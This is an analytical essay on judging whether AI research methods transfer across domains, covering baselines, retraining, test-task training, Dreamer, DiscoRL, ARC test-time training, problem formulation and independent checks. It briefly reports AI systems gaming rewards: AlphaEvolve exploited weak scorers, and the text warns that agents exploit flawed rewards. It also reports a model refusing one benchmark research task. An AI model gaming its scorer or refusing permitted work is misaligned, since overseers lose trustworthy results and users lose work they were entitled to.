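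In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) at Samsung tried the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a successor of the DGM, in two domains that were new to it. HGM gives preference to agents whose successors do well. The team used it to improve agents that plan trips and fill shopping baskets under many constraints, such as opening hours, budgets and coupon rules. They compared the original HGM with customised versions and with their own system, HGM-Dual. The table shows the percentage of plans that met every requirement after each method had generated 4,000 plans during its search.

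| System | Travel | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 25.0 | 50.8 |
| Original HGM | 30.4 | 50.8 |
| HGM with the same interface as HGM-Dual | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| HGM-Dual | 64.4 | 66.7 |

The original HGM hardly improved the agents, much as the original DGM had failed outside programming. The third row is a good example of a baseline with similar customisation. In travel, the adapted interface added about 26 points, and HGM-Dual's own ideas added another eight. If HGM-Dual had been compared only with the original HGM, all 34 points would have seemed to come from those ideas.

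Even this baseline did not receive quite the same help as HGM-Dual, which directs some of its edits at the most common types of error, using rules that people wrote for each domain to sort errors into types. When Paul and colleagues left the type of error out of the instructions for these edits in a shorter shopping experiment, HGM-Dual kept a little over half of its advantage on a measure of how many correct products it chose. The scores in the table also include tasks the system had practised on, which made up half of the 120 tasks in each domain.

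A third team, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), applied Hyperagents itself to a new domain. In *AEL*, they used it to divide money among ten stocks and compared it with their own method. They recorded their changes, which included describing the financial tools' output in the prompt, raising the number of rounds from the default of 10 to 20, and accepting new versions slightly worse than the best so far. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with how much returns vary.

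Hyperagents did poorly. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the first three versions worked, but the other 17 failed code checks, mostly because the code tried to load software that the test environment blocked. The paper gives Hyperagents' average Sharpe ratio as 0.72 in one place and 0.46 in another, and the five individual results it lists fit the lower figure better. Splitting the money equally scored 0.70, and the team's own method scored 2.13.

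This is weak evidence that Hyperagents does not work everywhere without further adjustment. Xu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the one that edited the code in the original experiments, and a fifth as many rounds as the main runs on papers and robots. The blocked software may have been a problem with their setup more than with the method. They also had an interest in their own method doing better, as the original researchers did in Hyperagents succeeding.

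## When does retraining for each domain undermine the claim?

A team can adapt a system to each domain by retraining it, even if its prompts and tools stay the same. Whether this retraining counts against a claim of transfer depends on what the team says has transferred.

### Three claims

Suppose a team reports high scores in chemistry, board games and mathematics and says its method "works everywhere". That claim could mean three things, which differ in how much work it would take to apply the method to a fourth domain.

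| Claim | What stays the same in every domain | What a new domain requires |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | The trained model | Only the task itself |
| Same procedure, fresh weights | The learning algorithm and its settings | Training data or a simulator, and computing time |
| Procedure tuned for each domain | The general design of the algorithm | All of that, plus trial runs to find good settings |

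Retraining is compatible with the same-procedure claim but not with the same-weights claim. If the same procedure has succeeded in three domains, someone working in a fourth has reason to expect the standard settings to work there, but not to expect anything the system learned about chemistry to help.

Tuning for each domain weakens the claim much further. Suppose an algorithm learns well with only one in 20 of its possible settings. A team that tries 60 random settings in each domain has a 95% chance of finding one that works, so it will probably succeed in all three domains. Someone who runs the algorithm once in a fourth domain, with a random setting, has a 5% chance of success. The tuned procedure may still be useful to a company with one valuable problem and plenty of computing power, but its successes are weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform without the search.

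### Training in one domain and testing in others

The same-weights claim is hard to support, partly because training a model for one domain can make it worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in four text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product that matches a request), Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments).

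The original model could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy in each of the four environments, and tested every copy in all four. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with each copy's own environment in bold.

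| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every copy improved by at least 20 points in its own environment, but the other 12 scores all fell. None of the four copies comes close to doing fairly well in every environment, though a reader who saw only the bold figures might imagine an agent that does.

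Similarity between environments poorly predicted how much training in one would hurt performance in another. SciWorld is much like a harder version of ALFWorld, yet the copy trained on ALFWorld did worse on SciWorld than the copies trained on WebShop (shopping) or Sokoban (pushing boxes). Liu and colleagues suggest that training does less harm elsewhere when the environment gives the agent more text to sift through and requires longer plans. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this, so they also added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the text during training. With this change, the WebShop copy's score on ALFWorld rose from 17.0 to 25.8, above the starting model's. Its scores on Sokoban and SciWorld also rose but stayed below the starting model's.

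These results are better evidence about forgetting than about transfer. The first stage of training covered every environment except Sokoban, so most of a copy's scores outside its own environment measure how well it retained earlier skills. The first stage also affected the Sokoban results. When the researchers started from a version that had practised only a little shopping, further training raised the Sokoban score slightly, from 12.5 to 14.0 with ALFWorld and to 12.8 with WebShop. Developers can also train one model in many environments at once, which the researchers did not try in this experiment.

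The gains from reinforcement learning in *The Generalization Spectrum* were all within programming, so they do not conflict with these findings. Liu and colleagues note that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from tests within one domain.

### Giving every model the same training

Developers prepare their models for popular benchmarks to different degrees, and outsiders can rarely find out how much. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this preparation "training on the test task". It includes adding exam-style questions to the training data, or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes scores hard to compare.

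One way to check whether a model's lead comes from better preparation is to give every model the same task-specific training before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70% on a chemistry test and model B scores 50%. If both score about 75% after studying the same 10,000 chemistry questions, A's lead probably came from better preparation. If A instead scores 85% and B 65% after that training, preparation is a less likely explanation.

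Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 56 base models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such preparation in their reports. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

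Among models given the same amount of computing power in general training, newer ones scored an average of 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models led by half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

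Models with more general training still scored higher after the control, so it did not simply make all the models equal. The researchers also checked that the control could remove a lead they had created. They gave some older models extra training on the test task, which put them 9 points ahead of the other older models on MMLU and 22 ahead on GSM8K. When both groups then received the same training, the difference almost disappeared.

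Another experiment helps to separate the effect of preparation from that of leaked questions. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, but they pulled ahead when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. Memorisation would not easily explain why the lead depended on the format.

After training on 600,000 examples, the older models may have caught up in mathematical ability as well as in familiarity with the test, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The choice of training data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

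Wang and Heckel therefore developed a version of the control that needs only one question with a known answer. After practising on that question, the model tries the benchmark's questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers it gives most often, without checking whether they are correct. In published results, specialised versions of one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but after this training the gap nearly vanished. Because the procedure supplies so little new information, the original model probably had most of the ability already. One specialised version, trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead, so some specialised training did produce a lasting improvement.

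Equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree more. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the control to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means the same order. This means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order roughly 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. The result supports the idea that a general factor underlies models' scores and that uneven preparation partly hides it.

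But the control cannot test whether a model works in an unfamiliar domain with the same weights, because it trains every model on the domain before measuring performance. The original scores are the relevant ones for someone who needs to use a model without further training. The control also requires access to the models' weights, so outsiders usually cannot apply it to the strongest commercial models.

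A method's baselines need equal training, as well as the same prompts and tools. A team that puts a chemistry-trained model in a new harness should compare the result with the same trained model in a simple harness.

### Dreamer

Some of the best evidence for a same-procedure claim comes from Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning algorithm described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained a new agent from scratch for each of more than 150 tasks in eight domains, always with the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate).

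A Dreamer agent has three neural networks. The world model learns from experience to predict what will happen after each action. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor and critic train on short sequences that the world model generates, so they need less experience of the real environment.

Fixed settings usually fail because domains differ in ways that upset the learning. One game might award a single point for success and another a thousand, so a learning rate that suits the first could make training unstable in the second. Dreamer reduces such differences by transforming large numbers with the function

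symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

This turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9, so a thousandfold difference becomes a tenfold one. The function also works for negative numbers. Other parts of the algorithm rescale expected rewards and balance the world model's training objectives.

The significance of Dreamer's scores depends on how the competing algorithms were tuned. Hafner and colleagues' main general-purpose baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm. They chose one group of PPO settings to do well across all domains, and checked that it matched a highly tuned version on one benchmark. Dreamer beat PPO in every domain. They also compared Dreamer with specialised algorithms, mostly using published results from other researchers who had tuned for each benchmark. Dreamer matched or beat most of these too, which is more impressive because the tuning favoured the specialised algorithms.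 On a test that allows only two hours of Atari play, they left the leading algorithm, EfficientZero, out of the comparison because it used a different version of the environment.

Some settings did vary between domains. The researchers adjusted how often the agent reused past experience to suit each benchmark's limit on new experience, and they ran between one and 64 copies of the environment at a time. The first choice affects performance, but it seems closer to setting a budget than to supplying expertise. The eight domains also overlap. Two consist of Atari games with different limits on experience, and another two contain the same 20 simulated robot tasks, one with camera images as input and the other with direct measurements.

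A bigger limitation is that the researchers developed Dreamer with many of these benchmarks in mind. An earlier version had already surpassed human performance on Atari, and they rejected some techniques that needed different settings for different domains. Dreamer's success with fixed settings therefore shows that one procedure can handle all these tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure would work in a domain that played no part in its design.

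*Minecraft* comes closest to such a domain. Training took too long for extensive tuning, so Hafner and colleagues used Dreamer's default settings. To get a diamond, the agent had to collect or make a series of items, starting with a log, and received a reward for each new one. All ten agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. None of the baselines did, although the researchers had tuned two of them for the game.

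People still made the task easier. They reduced the controls to 25 actions and provided simple commands for crafting. They also made blocks break much faster, because an agent acting at random would almost never hold the button down long enough to break one. The baselines had the same help, so it doesn't explain Dreamer's advantage. But each agent needed about 100 days of game time, while an experienced person takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The result is encouraging for someone with a fast simulator, but much less relevant to a chemist whose experiments take a day each. An agent trained on *Minecraft* would also have to start again to learn Atari.

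### Learning rules discovered by a computer

People wrote Dreamer's learning rule, but a computer can also discover one from experience in one set of environments. Researchers can then freeze the rule and test whether it trains new agents well in others. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this with DiscoRL, which they summarise on their project page, *disco rl*, and describe fully in *Nature*.

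In DiscoRL, the learning rule is a neural network that uses an agent's rewards and predictions to determine how to update the agent's own network. The rule starts out random and produces no useful updates. Many agents then learn from it at once, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the rule in the direction that would have improved their performance. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from random weights.

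The team discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then produced Disco103 by adding those collections to the discovery process, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat leading algorithms on several benchmarks, and that rules improved when discovery used more environments. This design tests whether a procedure transfers, and does so more directly than Dreamer's design, because it is clear which environments shaped the rule. People still chose the test environments and designed the discovery process.

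DeepMind released Disco103, so others can test it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used it as a reference while studying whether randomly generated games could produce a useful learning rule. GREMLIN's rule came from 16 games whose workings and rewards were set by random neural networks. Gaspard screened for games in which learning helped, froze the rule after about 225 million steps, and then used it to train new agents on six games designed by people.

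The table gives average final scores for five agents per game, each trained for 4 million steps. Higher is better, including for negative scores. DQN is the human-designed algorithm behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent.

| Game | GREMLIN before discovery | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
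| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN averaged higher than its untrained version on all six human-designed games, the 16 training games and four new generated games. Something in the rule therefore transferred from random games to quite different ones. But the untrained rule is a very weak baseline, and DQN did better than GREMLIN on each of the six human-designed games. The gains were also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule. Gaspard ran the discovery process only once, so another run might produce a better or worse rule.

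Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest, but both are Atari games, and Disco103 was discovered partly on Atari. DQN did better on Acrobot and LunarLander, the two games from outside Atari. This is only weak evidence against Disco103's generality, because Gaspard used much smaller agents and far less training than DeepMind did. The Atari agents also read the console's memory instead of the screen, so even those games were somewhat unfamiliar. Agents trained with Disco103 clearly learned something useful about Acrobot, where a score near −500 means almost never reaching the goal. So a frozen rule can work in a new environment without being the best choice there.

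### Test-time training

Test-time training is the hardest case to classify because it changes the model's weights for every test problem. If the same program starts the training each time and uses only information that comes with the problem, nobody has to choose data for each domain, and the retraining is part of the method. Such a method can support a claim that the same procedure works across domains, but the weights it produces for one problem may be useless for anything else.

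The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network of 27 million parameters, is a good example. Its developers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, reported in June 2025 that it had solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They attributed this to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module works with a fast one that handles details. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the benchmark's organisers checked the score and then changed one component at a time.

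HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden puzzles. The organisers considered this impressive for such a small model and saw no sign of severe overfitting to the public puzzles. But the brain-inspired design contributed little. When the organisers replaced it with an untuned transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. HRM also used more computing, which may explain part of that difference. The loop in which the model repeatedly revises its answer mattered much more. Allowing one revision during training added 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes in total doubled the score.

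The most important test for transfer changed HRM's training data. HRM had trained on the solved examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 whose final grids it would later have to complete. The answers to those grids stayed hidden, so this was not a leak. When the organisers removed the other 560 puzzles, HRM's score fell by only about 10 points, to 31%. Most of its original score therefore came from training on the examples in the test puzzles, not from practice on other puzzles.

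HRM cannot solve a new puzzle without updating its weights. During the test it receives the final grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the solved examples, so it must have learned what the label means during training. The result on the hidden puzzles is evidence that HRM's training procedure works on new ARC puzzles, but not that a trained HRM has a general ability to reason.

Because the model trained on all 400 evaluation puzzles together, training on some might still have improved its results on others. CompressARC, a method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, avoids this by starting a new network from random weights for every puzzle and training it on that puzzle alone. According to ARC Prize (2025), it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with only 76,000 parameters. Contaminated pretraining data cannot explain this result, because the networks had no pretraining. However,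 the designers' knowledge of the benchmark could still have shaped the method.

Such knowledge can matter a great deal. HRM's developers multiplied their training examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids, and the organisers found that this improved the score substantially. This works because a rotated ARC puzzle usually has a rotated solution. Rotation would fail for chess, where pawns move in only one direction. To apply the procedure to other domains, a team would have to find suitable transformations for each, or show that the procedure works without them.

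Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a more recent model, a transformer with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC material, including the solved examples in the evaluation puzzles. With this specialised training, it scored about 76% on the public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

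The model's designers built a lot of knowledge about ARC into it. Its vocabulary is ten colours and four markers that show where grids and rows begin or end, and every cell comes with its coordinates. The model cannot read a sentence, so its score is clearly not evidence of general reasoning. A large language model with the same score may have reached it in a more general way, but the score alone would not show this. The small model solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so its skill carried over poorly even to another benchmark with the same format.

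Outside ARC, the training can sometimes use the test's own score. *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025) describes a model that proposes molecules and is trained by reinforcement learning on each of four benchmark tasks. A group of 128 independently trained agents practically solved the benchmark. This is a reasonable way to search for molecules, because a chemist who can score candidates would want the search to use the scores. But it only works once somebody has turned the goal into a reward, and the agents will learn to exploit any mistakes in that reward.

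## What does it add if the system must formulate the problem itself?

In most of the tests described so far, as in the drug-design benchmark, people first decide what to aim for, how to represent the problem and how to score an attempt. Those decisions may be much of the work of solving the problem.

BACON, a discovery program from the late 1970s, rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from a table of each planet's distance from the Sun and orbital period. Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 141, and the two results also match for the other planets. A program that multiplies and divides columns will find this pattern fairly quickly. Kepler, however, had to work out from many kinds of observations that these two quantities were related.

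Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that AI research could not assume that representations come ready-made. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recounts their criticism that the makers of discovery programs had used hindsight to select and arrange the data so that the programs' rules could easily extract the right solution. Epstein writes in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* that with the right representation, "discovery becomes nearly effortless".

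### A scale of problem formulation

The table shows how much people could supply to a system working on chemistry. A scorer is a rule or program that turns each attempt into a number.

| What people supply | Chemistry example | What the system must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, representation and scorer | Pick a solvent and temperature from a list to maximise a calculated yield | Which candidates to try |
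| A question but no scorer | "Why does this reaction sometimes fail?", with the laboratory's records | What would count as an answer, and how to test it |
| A field or dataset | The laboratory's records | Which question to ask |
| An environment | Access to a working laboratory | What to observe and what to aim for |

Real systems often fall between these levels. People may leave the question open but provide carefully prepared data, or they may publish only the best of several papers a system writes. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada et al. (2025) read many of the system's papers to choose which to submit to a workshop.

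### Systems that start with a scorer

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model repeatedly rewrites the higher-scoring ones, and an evaluator, usually code written by the user, runs and scores the new versions. For mathematics, the programs are usually search procedures that have a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object they can.

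Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. The paper also reports the cases where it fell short. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. This is good evidence that one search method works across several branches of mathematics, but most of the problems had the same form, which was to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible.

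Setting up problems for AlphaEvolve took a lot of mathematical judgement. One problem was to find how many identical cylinders can all touch one another. The obvious scorer counts the cylinders that touch, but it gives no credit for a near miss. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, from a scorer based on the distances between cylinders. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a weak scorer, such as one that tested whether a function was positive everywhere by checking only sample points. It always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

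A very short hint could make a large difference. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The challenge is to make the set small. In a grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that about q^(3/2) points could be left out, without saying how, and it immediately found sets that left out a number of that order. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. In an unfamiliar domain, there may be nobody who knows enough about what is possible to give such a hint.

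Newer systems make more of the decisions about the search. The coding agent in *AgentDiscover* (2026) chooses which earlier attempts to revisit and which directions to abandon, but people still provide the problem statement and a fixed evaluator. Google's *Pro² Agent* (2026) keeps an explicit record of what might be preventing success on a research task and runs experiments to test these hypotheses. It therefore formulates smaller problems within a task that people have set.

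Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) applies a similar approach to scientific software. A language model writes a program, the system scores it, and a search rule picks a program to rewrite, favouring high scores but also giving some weight to programs it has seldom revisited. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, developed ERA on 16 contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. They then tested it on six problems from areas such as genomics, epidemiology and neuroscience. This is a better test of transfer than the trial of AlphaEvolve because the test problems came from a different collection than the development tasks. For each problem, people supplied a description, the data and the scorer, and often research ideas.

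The genomics task was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories without losing real biological differences. Of the 87 programs that ERA produced, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The source of the research idea seems to have mattered. Of the 66 programs that were based on existing methods or pairs of them, or were produced without advice, 35 beat the leaderboard, compared with only five of the 21 based on ideas from two of Google's AI research tools. ERA improved on the leaderboard even without advice, so it did not strictly need people's ideas.

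In epidemiology, 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the official US ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The comparison was retrospective, so the researchers could already know the outcomes, and it covered only three weeks. Ten of the 14 strategies combined existing models.

Other results were weaker. Two of the eight existing COVID-19 models that ERA re-created did worse than the originals. With GPT-5 as the language model, the best of 1,000 separate attempts at the genomics task beat ERA's search. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive models from scientific discovery, which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes.

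### TasteVal and the value of a scorer

Most research problems do not come with a scorer. TasteVal, a benchmark of AI research, ran some of its tasks both with and without one, which gives a rough idea of how much difference a scorer makes.

The main experiment in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same time limit. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

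The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline. The figure compares how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model's figure for that task would be 2. The figure doesn't measure how much better the model's final result was, so going on to beat the expert doesn't raise it.

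The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that was 20 times as efficient on one task and 0.2 times as efficient on another would average 2. Results varied widely between tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and its overall figure is 2.25 if that task is left out for the experts as well.

These tasks are open-ended in that they allow many approaches, but people chose the problem and provided quick, reliable scores. The LessWrong post *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* distinguishes strategic taste, or "picking what mountain to climb on", from tactical taste, which is about how to climb it. TasteVal measures tactical taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that it doesn't test whether a model can pick problems worth solving.

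Four of the tasks also had versions without a visible scorer. The models knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and they could not see the validation data. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures do not show that people would have done better under the same conditions.

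Without a scorer, the models had to find their own way to judge their progress, and in almost every run they built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Models can differ in how well they choose a measure of success, and a benchmark that supplies the measure will not show this difference.

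The main experiment also provides little evidence about invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none had a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined existing techniques. The tasks may not have required anything more original.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a scientist's research objective. In runs of up to 12 hours, it sends agents to analyse the data and search the literature, records their findings in a shared store, and uses them to decide what to investigate next. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. People provide no scorer, so Kosmos has to choose its own hypotheses and ways of testing them.

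*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes seven findings by the Kosmos system in fields including neuroscience, materials science and genetics. Three reproduce results that the system had not accessed during the run, and the other four add something new. In one of the three, the system received measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and had to explain why cooling protected them from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers, whose work was then unpublished. The seven findings are good evidence that one system can do useful analysis in several sciences, but they are highlights and don't show how often its runs fail.

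Outside scientists also checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. They judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results. Mitchener and colleagues think the lower accuracy of the second group is probably due to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. They did not evaluate whether Kosmos had chosen the analyses most likely to produce interesting results.

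The objectives were often quite specific. One was to determine how temperature, humidity and similar conditions during manufacturing affected the efficiency of a type of solar cell, which gave the system both the outcome to explain and the conditions to examine. The wording of an objective and the preparation of the data could both change the direction of the research.

In a study of Alzheimer's disease, researchers had already arranged samples of brain cells along a scale that closely followed the build-up of tau, a protein involved in the disease. Kosmos came up with the idea of looking for a breakpoint on the scale where another group of proteins began to decline, and found one. Mitchener and colleagues believe nobody had used the technique in this way before. But the analysis depended on a scale made by people, much as BACON depended on a table of planets that people had prepared.

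### When the system chooses the question

AutoDiscovery receives a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, tests it with code and uses the results to propose others. It chooses which lines of research to continue by looking for results that change a language model's judgment of whether a hypothesis is true. To measure the change, it prompts the model for that judgment several times without the evidence and several times with it.

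Suppose it says "true" in eight of ten answers beforehand and in none of ten afterwards. The method starts with one imaginary answer on each side and adds both sets of answers together, so its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true falls from 9/12, or 75%, to 9/22, or 41%. The result counts as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 50%.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields. With 500 hypotheses per dataset, the system found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. About 67% of a sample of its surprises also surprised people with postgraduate training in science or engineering. That share was 15% when the search instead favoured hypotheses that the model rated as interesting, and 21% when it favoured those rated as useful.

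The system chose its own questions, but people had decided that it should look for surprises. Surprising findings need not be valuable, and the annotators rated hypotheses from all the search criteria as almost equally interesting and useful. Facts that every specialist knows may also count as surprising if the model has little information about the field.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) specified only a broad area. The system used Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and a written procedure for generating and screening questions. After freezing the system, Fujimura reported all five runs in the final evaluation, including a pilot that he added to the count after seeing some of the later results. In each run, the agent wrote at least 15 candidate questions, chose one, did the research on public data and wrote a paper, all without research advice from people.

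All five runs produced a finished paper, on topics such as mapping small wetlands. Reviewers based on two other AI models judged the papers roughly good enough for a workshop, but gave them average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of 20 reviews, they considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Nobody checked these ratings against those of human reviewers.

Earlier development runs show that a short instruction can strongly influence the choice of question. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the same model proposed no questions about society in two successive runs. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so the sentence may not account for the whole shift. Still, a prompt that seems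 to leave the question open may largely determine its subject.

These research systems were all given more than an environment to start with. ARC-AGI-3's private games come closer to providing only an environment, because players have to discover the goal by acting.

### Why open formulation is stronger evidence

Prompts and problem statements can hide people's contributions. Suppose someone prompts a system to find the temperature between 60 and 90 degrees that gives the highest yield. Somebody has already worked out that temperature matters, which range to search and that yield is the right goal. A record of human changes might still list the prompt as a one-sentence description of the task, because it contains no advice on solving the problem. Comparing the system with a baseline given the same prompt would not reveal this help, because both would benefit from it equally.

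A system that must formulate the problem itself has to turn a vague difficulty into a well-defined task. Success is better evidence about unfamiliar domains, where there may be no expert to do this for it. This matters only if the claim of transfer covers situations without such an expert. A company that says its method can optimise anything with a reliable scorer does not have to show that the method can choose what to optimise. Failure on an open problem is also harder to interpret, since the system may have asked a poor question or failed to answer a good one.

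A serious objection is that a system free to choose its own problem can pick an easy one. In Fujimura's first development run, the instructions specified neither a field nor a procedure for choosing a question. The agent considered two candidates, chose an exact calculation related to the birthday problem in probability, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours available. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that automated research loops without outside direction tend to settle on small refinements of whatever already works best.

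A system can also choose a familiar problem, which weakens a claim of transfer. Four of Fujimura's five final studies used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images, even though no run could see another. Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, which required a recent technology with public data and answers the agent could check. Success on all five questions is therefore weaker evidence of breadth than their different subjects suggest.

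Outsiders can reduce this problem by choosing the field after the developers have frozen the system. They could then ask the system for a question and a research plan, and have specialists rate the question before anyone knows the answer. For comparison, the specialists could also rate questions from human researchers who had the same data and time, without being told which questions came from the system.

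Researchers often disagree when making such ratings, so Anthropic's benchmark of their preferences between AI safety research proposals concentrated on cases where they agreed. Fujimura also cites research in which AI-generated ideas seemed more novel than human experts' ideas but lost their advantage once people carried them out. The specialists should therefore judge the results as well as the questions. They should also consider how much knowledge of the field the work required, since a system told to study ecology can still choose a question that is mostly about statistics.

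## What makes a check of the outcome independent?

Suppose an AI recommends conditions for a chemical reaction, and a program its developers wrote predicts a yield of 90%. A chemist elsewhere then runs the reaction and gets 35%. The chemist's result is better evidence because the developers had no part in the experiment, the AI had no chance to tailor its answer to the experiment's weaknesses, and a real reaction does not depend on the program's assumptions.

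### Three questions about a check

The independence of a check depends partly on who wrote it, chose the pass mark and decided borderline cases. Developers can easily settle on a standard that their system happens to meet, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

Independence also depends on whether the system could optimise against the check. If a check wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a single bad answer will rarely pass, but a search that generates 10,000 bad answers will find about ten that pass and keep them because they score well. This can happen even if outsiders wrote the check, as long as the system can run it repeatedly.

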